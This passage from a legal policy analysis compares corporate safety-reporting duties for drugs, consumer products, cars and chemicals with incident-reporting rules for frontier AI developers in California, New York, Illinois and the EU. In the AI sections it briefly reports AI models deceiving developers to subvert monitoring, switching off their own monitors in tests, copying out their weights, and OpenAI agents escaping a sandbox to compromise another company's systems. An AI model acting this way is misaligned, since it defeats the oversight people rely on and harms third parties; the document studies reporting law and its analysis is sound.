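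GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report the data, and a federal judge fined it $242,612,800 for that offence. The fine was part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered the marketing of other drugs. GSK broke sections 301(e) and 505(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the law firm Hunton, and prosecutors did not have to find a false statement to charge it under either section.

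The Justice Department also acknowledged that GSK had given the FDA the data "in other forms", so the offence was narrower than the concealment that Marinovic and Varas describe. They credit four employees with exposing the concealment, but the four whistleblower lawsuits described in the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud* concerned the promotion of other drugs.

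Even a fine of that size for putting data in the wrong place is defensible, because the FDA uses annual reports to decide whether a drug is still safe and to notice trends. A reviewer who reads several years of them expects to see every relevant study. An agency that receives thousands of documents can easily have a study on file without anyone connecting it to the others. If companies could satisfy the duty by putting the data in any document they liked, they could hide the worst results.

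GSK separately agreed to pay $657 million over claims that it had misled doctors. The government alleged that sales staff had said Avandia improved cholesterol, although no well-controlled study supported this, and that company programmes had suggested benefits for the heart despite the warnings on the label. GSK settled these allegations of false statements and half-truths without a finding of liability. The larger of the two payments resolved claims about what federal and state health programmes had spent on prescriptions, so comparing the amounts is not a fair measure of how seriously the law takes each kind of wrong.

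The settlement also required more of GSK than the rules it had broken. The company agreed to publish all its studies on people, including those with bad results. Its American president had to certify every year that the company had properly reported everything it was required to report, so if staff withheld any of that information, the certification would also be false.

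## When does a company count as knowing, and how fast must it speak?

During trials, a drug company's 15 days to report a serious, unexpected event usually start when the company decides that the event must be reported, and a company that dislikes reporting can put off that decision. Once the drug is on the market, the 15 days start when the company first hears of the event, for example from a hospital, which it can't delay. The starting point of a reporting deadline can therefore matter more than its length, and lawmakers set it by defining when a company counts as knowing something.

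### Three knowledge standards

Suppose a company that sells electric heaters receives four complaints about scorched casings in January, and a clerk files them unread. On 2 March an engineer tests a returned heater and finds that the thermostat can stick, which lets the casing overheat. In June, after more tests, a committee concludes that the heater is dangerous.

Under a *recognition* standard, such as the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.9(b), the duty to report begins in June, when the company reaches its own conclusion. Under a *reasonable support* standard, it begins in March, because the engineer's test gives a reasonable person grounds for the conclusion, whatever the committee thinks. Under a *due care* standard, it begins soon after the January complaints, because a careful company would have read them, tested a heater and found the fault.

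A company that would rather not know about a problem can study a worrying result for months, keep the news from the managers who decide, leave complaints unread, or never run the test. Under a recognition standard, the company benefits from all of these. A reasonable-support standard removes the benefit of slow study. It also removes the benefit of keeping managers uninformed, if the law treats the company as knowing what its engineers know. Only a due-care standard covers the unread complaints.

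Even a due-care standard does little to encourage optional tests that no warning has prompted, because a careful company investigates the warnings it receives. Polinsky and Shavell's objection that a duty to disclose discourages companies from looking for risks therefore still mostly applies to exploratory tests, whichever standard is used.

Stricter standards also give a firm reason to report everything if it expects officials to judge it in hindsight. Once a heater has burned down a house, four complaints look like an obvious warning, though the company may have received hundreds that month about other things. But to enforce a recognition standard, an agency must prove what people at the company thought, while under a reasonable support standard it can ask an independent expert what the test result means.

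### The consumer product clock

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires anyone who makes, imports, distributes or sells a consumer product to "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) of certain safety problems. The duty begins when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

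CPSC (2019) interprets this duty in 16 CFR Part 1115. It treats a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to check complaints, and as having information once an employee who can appreciate its significance has received it.

Part 1115 then divides "immediately" into three periods, which exclude weekends and holidays. If the heater company had received no complaints and the engineer's test on Monday 2 March 2026 was the first sign of trouble, the timeline would be as follows.

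| Working day | Date | What the rules expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 2 March | The engineer finds that the thermostat can stick |
| 5 | Monday 9 March | The news has reached the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting |
| 15 | Monday 23 March | The company has finished investigating whether it must report |
| 16 | Tuesday 24 March | The company has reported to the CPSC, within 24 hours |

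These are outer limits. A company gets the ten days to investigate only when the information is not clearly reportable. If the engineer's test leaves no doubt, the company has to report by 10 March. If a second heater catches fire on the third day of the investigation and makes it clear that the company must report, the 24 hours start then. A company may investigate for longer than ten days only if it can show that a longer period is reasonable.

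After ten days, the CPSC treats the company as knowing everything that a diligent investigation would have found, so a company that investigated badly or not at all is in the same legal position as one that found the fault. The nuclear rule has no provision like this.

The CPSC also reduces the drawbacks of reporting early. A company may deny in its report that the product is defective, and the agency doesn't routinely publish reports before its staff have made a preliminary finding about the hazard. It urges companies to report when in doubt.

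A company that files late also has to document the delay, because it must say in the full report when and how it obtained the information and give a chronology that begins with the first sign of the problem. It could hide the delay only by making a false statement. The CPSC also lists safety-related design changes among the information that companies should evaluate, so a firm that quietly improved the thermostat in new heaters would still have to consider the older heaters in people's homes.

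### What General Motors knew

Carmakers have a recognition standard. They must notify NHTSA within five working days, but that period starts only when the manufacturer learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it is related to safety.

The faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar cars was dangerous because a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position, which disabled the airbags. Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, gave the agency's account of who at General Motors (GM) had known what. A supplier explained the airbag problem to GM in 2009, and by September 2012 an engineer had described both problems in one email. In the same period, senior executives received detailed briefings, and similar information came out in a legal deposition.

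In December 2013 one GM committee agreed to recommend a recall to a second committee, made up of executives. The executives met on 17 December but did not agree to report the defect, and one asked what the rush was. They decided to report it at their next meeting, on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA five working days later, on 7 February.

GM reported on time if the five days ran from the executives' decision. But it admitted in its consent order with NHTSA that it had missed the deadline, so no court had to decide when the five days began. If the consumer product timetable had applied to cars, the engineer's email alone would have required a report by late October 2012, more than 15 months before GM reported.

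NHTSA could not easily have found the defect on its own. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it reviewed data on Cobalt airbags in 2007 and 2010 and each time concluded that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation.

Friedman also said that GM's training materials discouraged employees from using words such as "defect" and "dangerous". Under a recognition standard, an agency depends on internal documents to prove what the company had concluded, so staff who avoid the word "defect" leave less evidence that anyone recognised one. Careful wording can also have an innocent purpose, since an engineer's first guess may be wrong and lawyers may later quote it.

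GM paid a $35 million penalty for late notice, or about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars in the recall. That was the legal maximum for a related series of violations. Without that cap, the limit of $7,000 per vehicle would have allowed a penalty of $15.3 billion.

The changes GM had to make may have mattered more than the money. It could no longer delay a meeting about a possible recall on the grounds that it had not yet found the cause of a defect or a way to fix it. For a year, it also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. The list removed the recognition problem, because GM had to report issues before deciding whether they were defects.

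### A duty attached to research

A chemical company must report evidence of a substantial risk even if nobody has been hurt and nothing has leaked. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents such a risk to health or the environment. They must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) unless they know it has already been adequately informed. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress was responding to concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers such as vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

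A laboratory result can therefore start the reporting period. A company that finds a significant increase in tumours among rats has to consider reporting it, even if the chemical is still in development and the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

When EPA proposed its interpretation in 1977, it wanted reports of information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Many commenters doubted that the law allowed this. In its 1978 policy statement, EPA dropped the phrase but stressed that information well short of proof can reasonably support a conclusion.

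EPA's 2003 guidance treats preliminary results from unfinished studies as reportable where appropriate. It also adds a form of due care by counting information that a "prudent person" in the company's position would have. It gives companies 30 calendar days to report, up from 15 working days, because EPA's experience using the reports had convinced it that the longer period would do no harm. The guidance is not binding, but companies are still legally bound by the duty to report.

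The chemical duty also falls on individual employees who can appreciate what the information means. A company can relieve most employees of this duty by setting up an internal procedure that tells them what to report and to whom. The company must also tell each employee in writing whether it passed their report on to EPA and, if it did not, remind them of their right to go to EPA directly. Such a rule would have greatly helped an engineer at GM who raised the alarm in 2012, and it would help a nuclear operator whose manager does nothing.

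Despite the broad wording, EPA has received a few hundred of these notices a year, more than 20,000 in total since 1977, which is far fewer than the urgent trial reports sent to the FDA's cancer office. The number is low partly because chemical tests produce far fewer events than cancer trials, and partly because some companies did not report what they should have.

### The audit

EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes how some companies had failed to report serious effects because they first weighed each finding against everything else they knew about the chemical. EPA's view was that companies should report certain results, such as tumours or birth defects in animals, without that further evaluation. Weighing the evidence is good scientific practice, but a company doing so in private has an interest in the outcome, and EPA can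 do its own weighing only if it has the study.

Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation, which EPA denied, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies. EPA responded to the second complaint by offering an amnesty with fixed penalties. A company that signed up agreed to search its files, hand over what it should have reported, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total.

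Several companies paid the full $1 million. To reach that amount, a company had to submit at least 67 studies if all of them concerned people, or at least 167 if none did. Fourteen years after the duty took effect, these companies together had therefore still not submitted hundreds of reportable studies.

EPA used a similar arrangement with Hewlett-Packard in a later case. The company's audit produced nine substantial-risk reports. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar case if the settlement had not capped the company's liability for the whole audit at $600,000. A firm that fears an unlimited fine for each old study has good reason not to search its files, and a cap weakens that reason.

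### DuPont's unreported data

DuPont joined the 1991 audit and settled with EPA under it in October 1996, but it did not hand over one of the most important results in its files.

Since 1951 DuPont had used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies, and found the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from a human mother to her fetus. EPA learned of this on 6 March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over the local drinking water, sent the agency documents he had obtained from DuPont.

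Nakayama (2005), who headed EPA's enforcement, sets out the agency's case against DuPont in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*. EPA eventually alleged eight violations. Besides the 1981 data, DuPont had not reported that tap water in homes near the plant exceeded the company's own safety guideline, which it understood in 1987 and confirmed in 1988 and 1991. It had also withheld three rat studies from 1997 and two sets of blood tests on people living near the plant.

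One allegation was that DuPont gave EPA an incomplete answer. In May 1997, under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, EPA requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's June reply left out the 1981 data. Under EPA's penalty policy, the fine for that omission was up to $312,300. The potential fine for failing to volunteer the data was far larger, because EPA could count a separate penalty for each day. It came to $183.8 million, based on 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500.

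DuPont could dispute that figure. It argued that the human data only confirmed similar animal data it had already submitted, and did not prove a substantial risk. If a judge had agreed that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's policy would have divided the penalty by 30, to $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit barred most of the daily penalties, which would have left $16.6 million. If it had won both the disruption and time-limit arguments, the penalty would have been about $550,000, and a stricter reading of the time limit would have left nothing.

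DuPont settled with EPA, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. It was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained. DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*.

The penalty for nearly 20 years of silence was under 6% of the theoretical maximum, and EPA might never have learned of the data without Bilott's lawsuit. The reasonable support standard gave EPA a good case once it had the documents, but it did not help the agency find them. The prosecution also changed other companies' behaviour. Nakayama reports that after EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, companies submitted significantly more substantial-risk notices, and more useful information that fell below the threshold for a notice.

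### Why many regimes use both a list and a residual duty

A list of triggers would probably have missed the 1981 result, because the babies' blood tests were not an accident, a spill or a breach of a limit, and a drafter in 1976 could hardly have foreseen them. A residual duty can cover such a finding because it depends on what the information means.

Listed triggers give companies fair warning of what to report. A night-shift worker can apply them, and an agency can prove a violation by showing that the event happened and no report arrived. A residual duty leaves more room for honest error and argument. EPA suspended its guidance on environmental contamination in 1991 because companies could not tell what they had to report. That confusion, together with the terms of the audit, weakened the agency's case over DuPont's tap-water results. The judge admitted to "great difficulty making sense"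 of the audit documents, and EPA feared it would recover nothing on that charge.

When EPA consulted on new guidance in 1993, companies asked for as many "bright lines" as possible. EPA responded by adding lists to the residual duty, which leave less room for argument about what is reportable while the duty still covers risks its drafters did not foresee. Cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious incapacity are so grave that a company should report evidence of them largely regardless of how many people are exposed. Other effects are reportable only if exposure could be significant. Companies need not report contamination at or below an official safety benchmark, such as a drinking-water limit, or results that merely confirm a well-known effect.

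Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers to report certain lawsuits. CPSC expects a report under the general duty long before then, because a company usually has the relevant facts before a case ends. If a lawsuit report arrives and the agency has no earlier notice on file, it has reason to investigate. Listing lawsuits as a trigger therefore makes it riskier to ignore the general duty, which is otherwise hard to enforce.

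Listed and general reporting duties can overlap or exclude each other. The nuclear rule lets a listed duty replace the general one, which avoids duplicate reports. The CPSC accepts the overlap and tells companies that reporting a lawsuit does not replace a report under section 15(b). Duplicates take officials some time to read, but a gap can leave them without the information for months, so overlap is usually safer.

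The main rules compare as follows, with the vehicle rule added.

| Rule | Trigger | When the company counts as knowing | Clock | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: 50.9(b) | Information with a significant implication for public safety or national defence | When it has itself identified the information as significant | 2 working days | NRC regional office |
| Nuclear: 50.72 | Listed plant events | Usually obvious from the event | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC |
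| Financial (US): Form 8-K, item 1.05 | A material cyber incident | When it decides the incident is material, without unreasonable delay | 4 business days | SEC and the public |
| Financial (UK): Principle 11 | Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about | Whether or not it recognised the significance | Immediately, for serious problems | FCA, in confidence |
| Drug in trials | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | When it first receives the information | 7 days | FDA |
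| Drug in trials | A study suggesting a significant risk to people | When it determines that the study qualifies | 15 days | FDA and the trial doctors |
| Drug on the market | Serious and unexpected event | When it first receives the information | 15 days | FDA |
| Vehicles | A safety defect | When it decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety | 5 working days | NHTSA |
| Consumer products: section 15(b) | A broken safety rule, a potentially hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | When information reasonably supports the conclusion, including what due care would have revealed | 24 hours, after up to 15 working days to pass on and investigate the news | CPSC |
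| Chemicals: TSCA 8(e) | A substantial risk to health or the environment | When information reasonably supports the conclusion, including what a prudent person would know | 30 calendar days | EPA |

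## What must AI developers report unprompted under current law?

Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the companies training the most capable AI models to report certain events to the state. The European Union imposes a similar duty, but the US federal government does not. Almost all of these duties apply only when a listed event occurs, and most of the events on the states' lists count only if somebody has already been harmed.

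The state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training that adapts it. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must send the state regular risk summaries.

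### California's four incidents

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of the three laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The term covers four kinds of event.

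| Critical safety incident | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes, though damage to property may be enough |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

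Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

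A developer has nothing to report under the heading for stolen weights until someone is injured, which is too late for the report to work as a warning. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so officials could do most to prevent harm in the first days after the theft. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, to include a theft that damages property.

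Developers and officials could disagree about how much harm the second kind of incident requires. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk has materialised only once a disaster has reached the scale set in the statute. An official could reply that the definition requires only "harm", without specifying an amount, so an attack with a model-designed pathogen that injured three people would qualify. Under the developer's reading, the state would get formal notice only of disasters it already knew about.

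Losing control of a model does not count as a reportable incident if nobody is hurt, even if the model does damage elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026.

Only the fourth kind can require a report before any harm occurs. It exempts tests for a good reason. Developers try to provoke models into deceiving them, and a duty to report each success could overwhelm officials with notices, as happened at the FDA's cancer office. It could also discourage testing, which is Polinsky and Shavell's objection to mandatory disclosure. But the exemption covers the setting where a developer is most likely to catch a model deceiving it. If testers provoke a model into switching off its own monitor, the developer has no duty to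 tell the OES, however alarming the result.

The legislature's stated purpose was wider than its list of four incidents. It found that incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the emergence of such a capability is not itself one of the four. The developer in the earlier example, whose model broke into a test network on 12 May, would have no incident to report, because nobody was hurt and the model did what its engineers had set it to do.

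### How fast, and with what penalty

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers can file confidentially and members of the public can also report incidents.

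SB 53 doesn't define "discovery." If discovery requires the developer to have concluded that an incident occurred, California has adopted something close to the nuclear recognition standard, and the developer can take its time deciding. This matters most for the fourth kind of incident, because engineers could debate for months whether a model's deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and SB 53, unlike the consumer product rules, sets no time limit on such debates.

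A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, whereas NHTSA's standing order requires companies to update their crash reports. A developer could therefore report on day 15 that a model had deceived its monitors for a week, discover on day 30 that the deception had lasted six months, and not have to tell the OES unless its first report was misleading when made.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Unlike the chemical law in DuPont's case, SB 53 does not count each day a company fails to report as a new violation. The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents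 but face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

### Summaries, release reports and misleading statements

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large frontier developer must also send the OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. This is the part of SB 53 most likely to alert officials to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. An earlier version would have made these assessments public, according to the committee analysis, but the final law keeps them confidential.

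If the developer in the example sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the OES could learn of the 12 May result by 30 June, seven weeks later. That will happen only if the company has assessed what the result means for the risk of using the model internally and includes it in the summary, which can leave out a great deal. The duty does not cover dangers that come only from customers' use of the model.

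Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how they assess and manage such risks, and must explain any material change to it within 30 days. Neither duty requires a developer to revise a transparency report when it learns something new about a model it has already released. It must publish a new report only if it substantially modifies the model.

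SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and what a large frontier developer says about following its framework. It applies to blog posts and interviews as well as filings, and it covers half-truths because they are misleading. It does not mention omissions, so a pure omission probably does not violate it.

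A developer escapes liability if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. SB 53 therefore excuses more honest mistakes than the nuclear law did at North Anna, but VEPCO might still have lost under it, because the company had begun studying the fault a week before it denied suspecting one. The AI developer in the example would risk liability only by repeating its March claim after the May test, when the claim would no longer be reasonable.

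### New York kept the faster clock and gave up the wider trigger

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a much broader reporting law. Legislators passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that they would rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the chronology by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

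The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a developer to disclose a "safety incident". That meant a known case of critical harm or one of four lesser events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) replaced the list of incidents with California's four, word for word.

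| Event | 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked weights, nobody hurt | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Reportable on the same condition | Not listed |
| A model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request | Reportable on the same condition | Only if it causes death or bodily injury, or involves deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
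| Unauthorised use of a model | Reportable on the same condition | Not listed |

The final version can still cover events in the third and fourth rows if they lead to harm from a catastrophic risk. The largest loss is the 2025 version's trigger for failed safeguards (second row), which the final version lacks.

Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some of the wording did deserve this criticism. AI agents constantly take steps that no user specifically requested, and people break companies' terms of use every day, so a developer would have had to decide which of these events showed an increased risk of disaster. But the state could have clarified those two triggers and kept the ones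 for theft and failed controls, which are far easier to recognise.

Legislators did better on timing. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders resisted the governor's proposal to adopt California's 15-day deadline and require a report only once an incident had definitively taken place. The final law gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger is the reasonable support standard from chemical and consumer product law. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

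The two versions also treat false statements differently. The 2025 bill made it unlawful to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. The final version follows California's ban, which doesn't mention omissions or require proof of knowledge. The state can now act against a careless false statement made anywhere, but it no longer has explicit power to act against deliberate omissions from a safety document. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

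Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department already requires the firms it supervises to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Large developers pay for the office and must give it a named contact, so a company unsure whether an event qualifies will have somebody to ask.

Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners, addresses and contacts, and renew it every two years or whenever that information materially changes. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in the statement. New York does not require similar updates to what a developer has told the public about the dangers of its models.

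### Illinois added auditors

Illinois's governor signed the third law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four incidents, so it doesn't require developers to report a theft that injures nobody either. A developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York has the same deadline. Large developers send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as in the other states, but may change the schedule only if the agency agrees. New York's office must also agree to any change there.

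The Act is the only state law that requires an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

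An auditor could discover that a company had left an alarming result out of its summaries. The audit does not directly cover the separate section on incident reports, although the auditor will see whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents. Illinois auditors, unlike British auditors of financial firms, have no duty to alert officials to what they find. The state learns of the problem from the company's redacted copy of the audit report, perhaps months after the auditor noticed it. The state can ask for the full report, but the law lets the developer keep its redactions.

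### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred, but the notice concerns whether the model is powerful enough to come under the rules and need not describe any particular danger.

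Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list is broader than the American ones, since one seriously ill person or one badly damaged building is enough. Like the American rules, Article 55 mostly requires reports only after something has gone wrong. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, but they have to hand it over only on request.

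The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of what the Act leaves open. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has to show some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code sets the following deadlines for a first report, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

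| Event | Reporting clock |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A signatory whose weights were stolen would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even if nobody had been hurt.

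The Code also requires a signatory to give the AI Office a *model report* before selling a model, explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include serious incidents, near misses and material changes in what the model can do, such as through "access to additional tools". The signatory must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an updated report at least every six months.

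This would probably have covered the 12 May result, which followed such a change of tools, if the developer had filed a model report relying on its March claim. But the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update, so a company could spend weeks reassessing the risk before the five days began. A short preliminary notice would solve this, though the Code requires one only for serious incidents.

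Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

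### The federal government

No federal law requires an AI developer, as such, to tell the government about a dangerous finding. For much of the past year, the Trump administration has focused on limiting state AI rules. Executive Order 14365 (11 December 2025) threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not in California, New York or Illinois.

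A second order came out on 1 June 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare still considers the result licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether participating companies promise to report what they learn later.

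Early access does not replace that promise. Officials may find a danger themselves during the 30 days, but the 12 May discovery came after the developer had filed its safety report. Prosecutors also could not easily use section 1001 against a participant that stayed quiet, because a voluntary framework does not by itself create the specific duty to disclose that *Safavian* requires.

Congress may eventually make the states' approach national. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Dunne describes as a proposal to make the three states' regime federal. OpenAI's blueprint proposed codifying the same state laws and then barring states from passing their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. That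 consensus does not justify copying the states' definition of an incident as well. If Congress copied that definition and overrode state law, no state could later add a reporting trigger for stolen weights or failed safeguards.

All three state laws already let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated standard satisfies the state's reporting requirement, but it violates state law if it then breaks that standard. Because a guidance document can qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a company that chose it. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that included independent audits.

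### Is there a residual duty?

The duties sort as follows.

| Duty | Where | Type | Reporting clock | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | California | Listed trigger | 15 days from discovery | OES |
| Critical safety incident | New York, from 2027 | Listed trigger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incident | Illinois | Listed trigger | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
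| Incident posing imminent danger to life | All three states | Listed trigger | 24 hours from discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| Summary of risk from internal use | All three states | Scheduled report | Every 3 months, unless rescheduled | Same state office as incident reports |
| Transparency report | All three states | Scheduled report | At or before release | The public |
| Change to the framework | All three states | Listed trigger | 30 days | The public |
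| Audit report | Illinois, from 2028 | Scheduled report | Yearly, within 30 days of receipt | The public, the agency and the Attorney General |
| Model meets the systemic-risk test | EU | Listed trigger | 2 weeks | European Commission |
| Serious incident | EU | Listed trigger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office |
| Update to the model report | EU, Code signatories | Closest to a residual duty | Reasonable time, then 5 business days | AI Office |

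Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three state laws has a residual duty like the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.9(b). In California, a frontier developer that recognises a serious danger the law does not list can wait until its next summary to report it, and can leave it out even then if the danger is unrelated to internal use.

The Code's update rule comes closest. It is stricter than the nuclear rule because it applies once a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe its safety case has failed, even if the signatory has not drawn that conclusion. But it is also narrower, because it protects the accuracy of a report about a model on the market. A danger in a model that the company has never released and uses only for its own research might not make any report the AI Office holds inaccurate.

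New York could require more reporting without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to require developers to correct a transparency report when a new finding contradicts it. A company might object that the legislature deliberately removed the wider triggers in March 2026, and that an agency should not restore them by regulation. But a correction rule would be easier to defend than a new list of incidents, because the Act already requires the reports and the legislature never rejected a duty to keep them accurate.

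## What did the AI incidents and discoveries of 2026 show about these duties?

California's duty to report AI incidents had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, but a state official said the law had not required a report. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a discovery that they had first reported to the US government, and no AI law appears to have required that report either.

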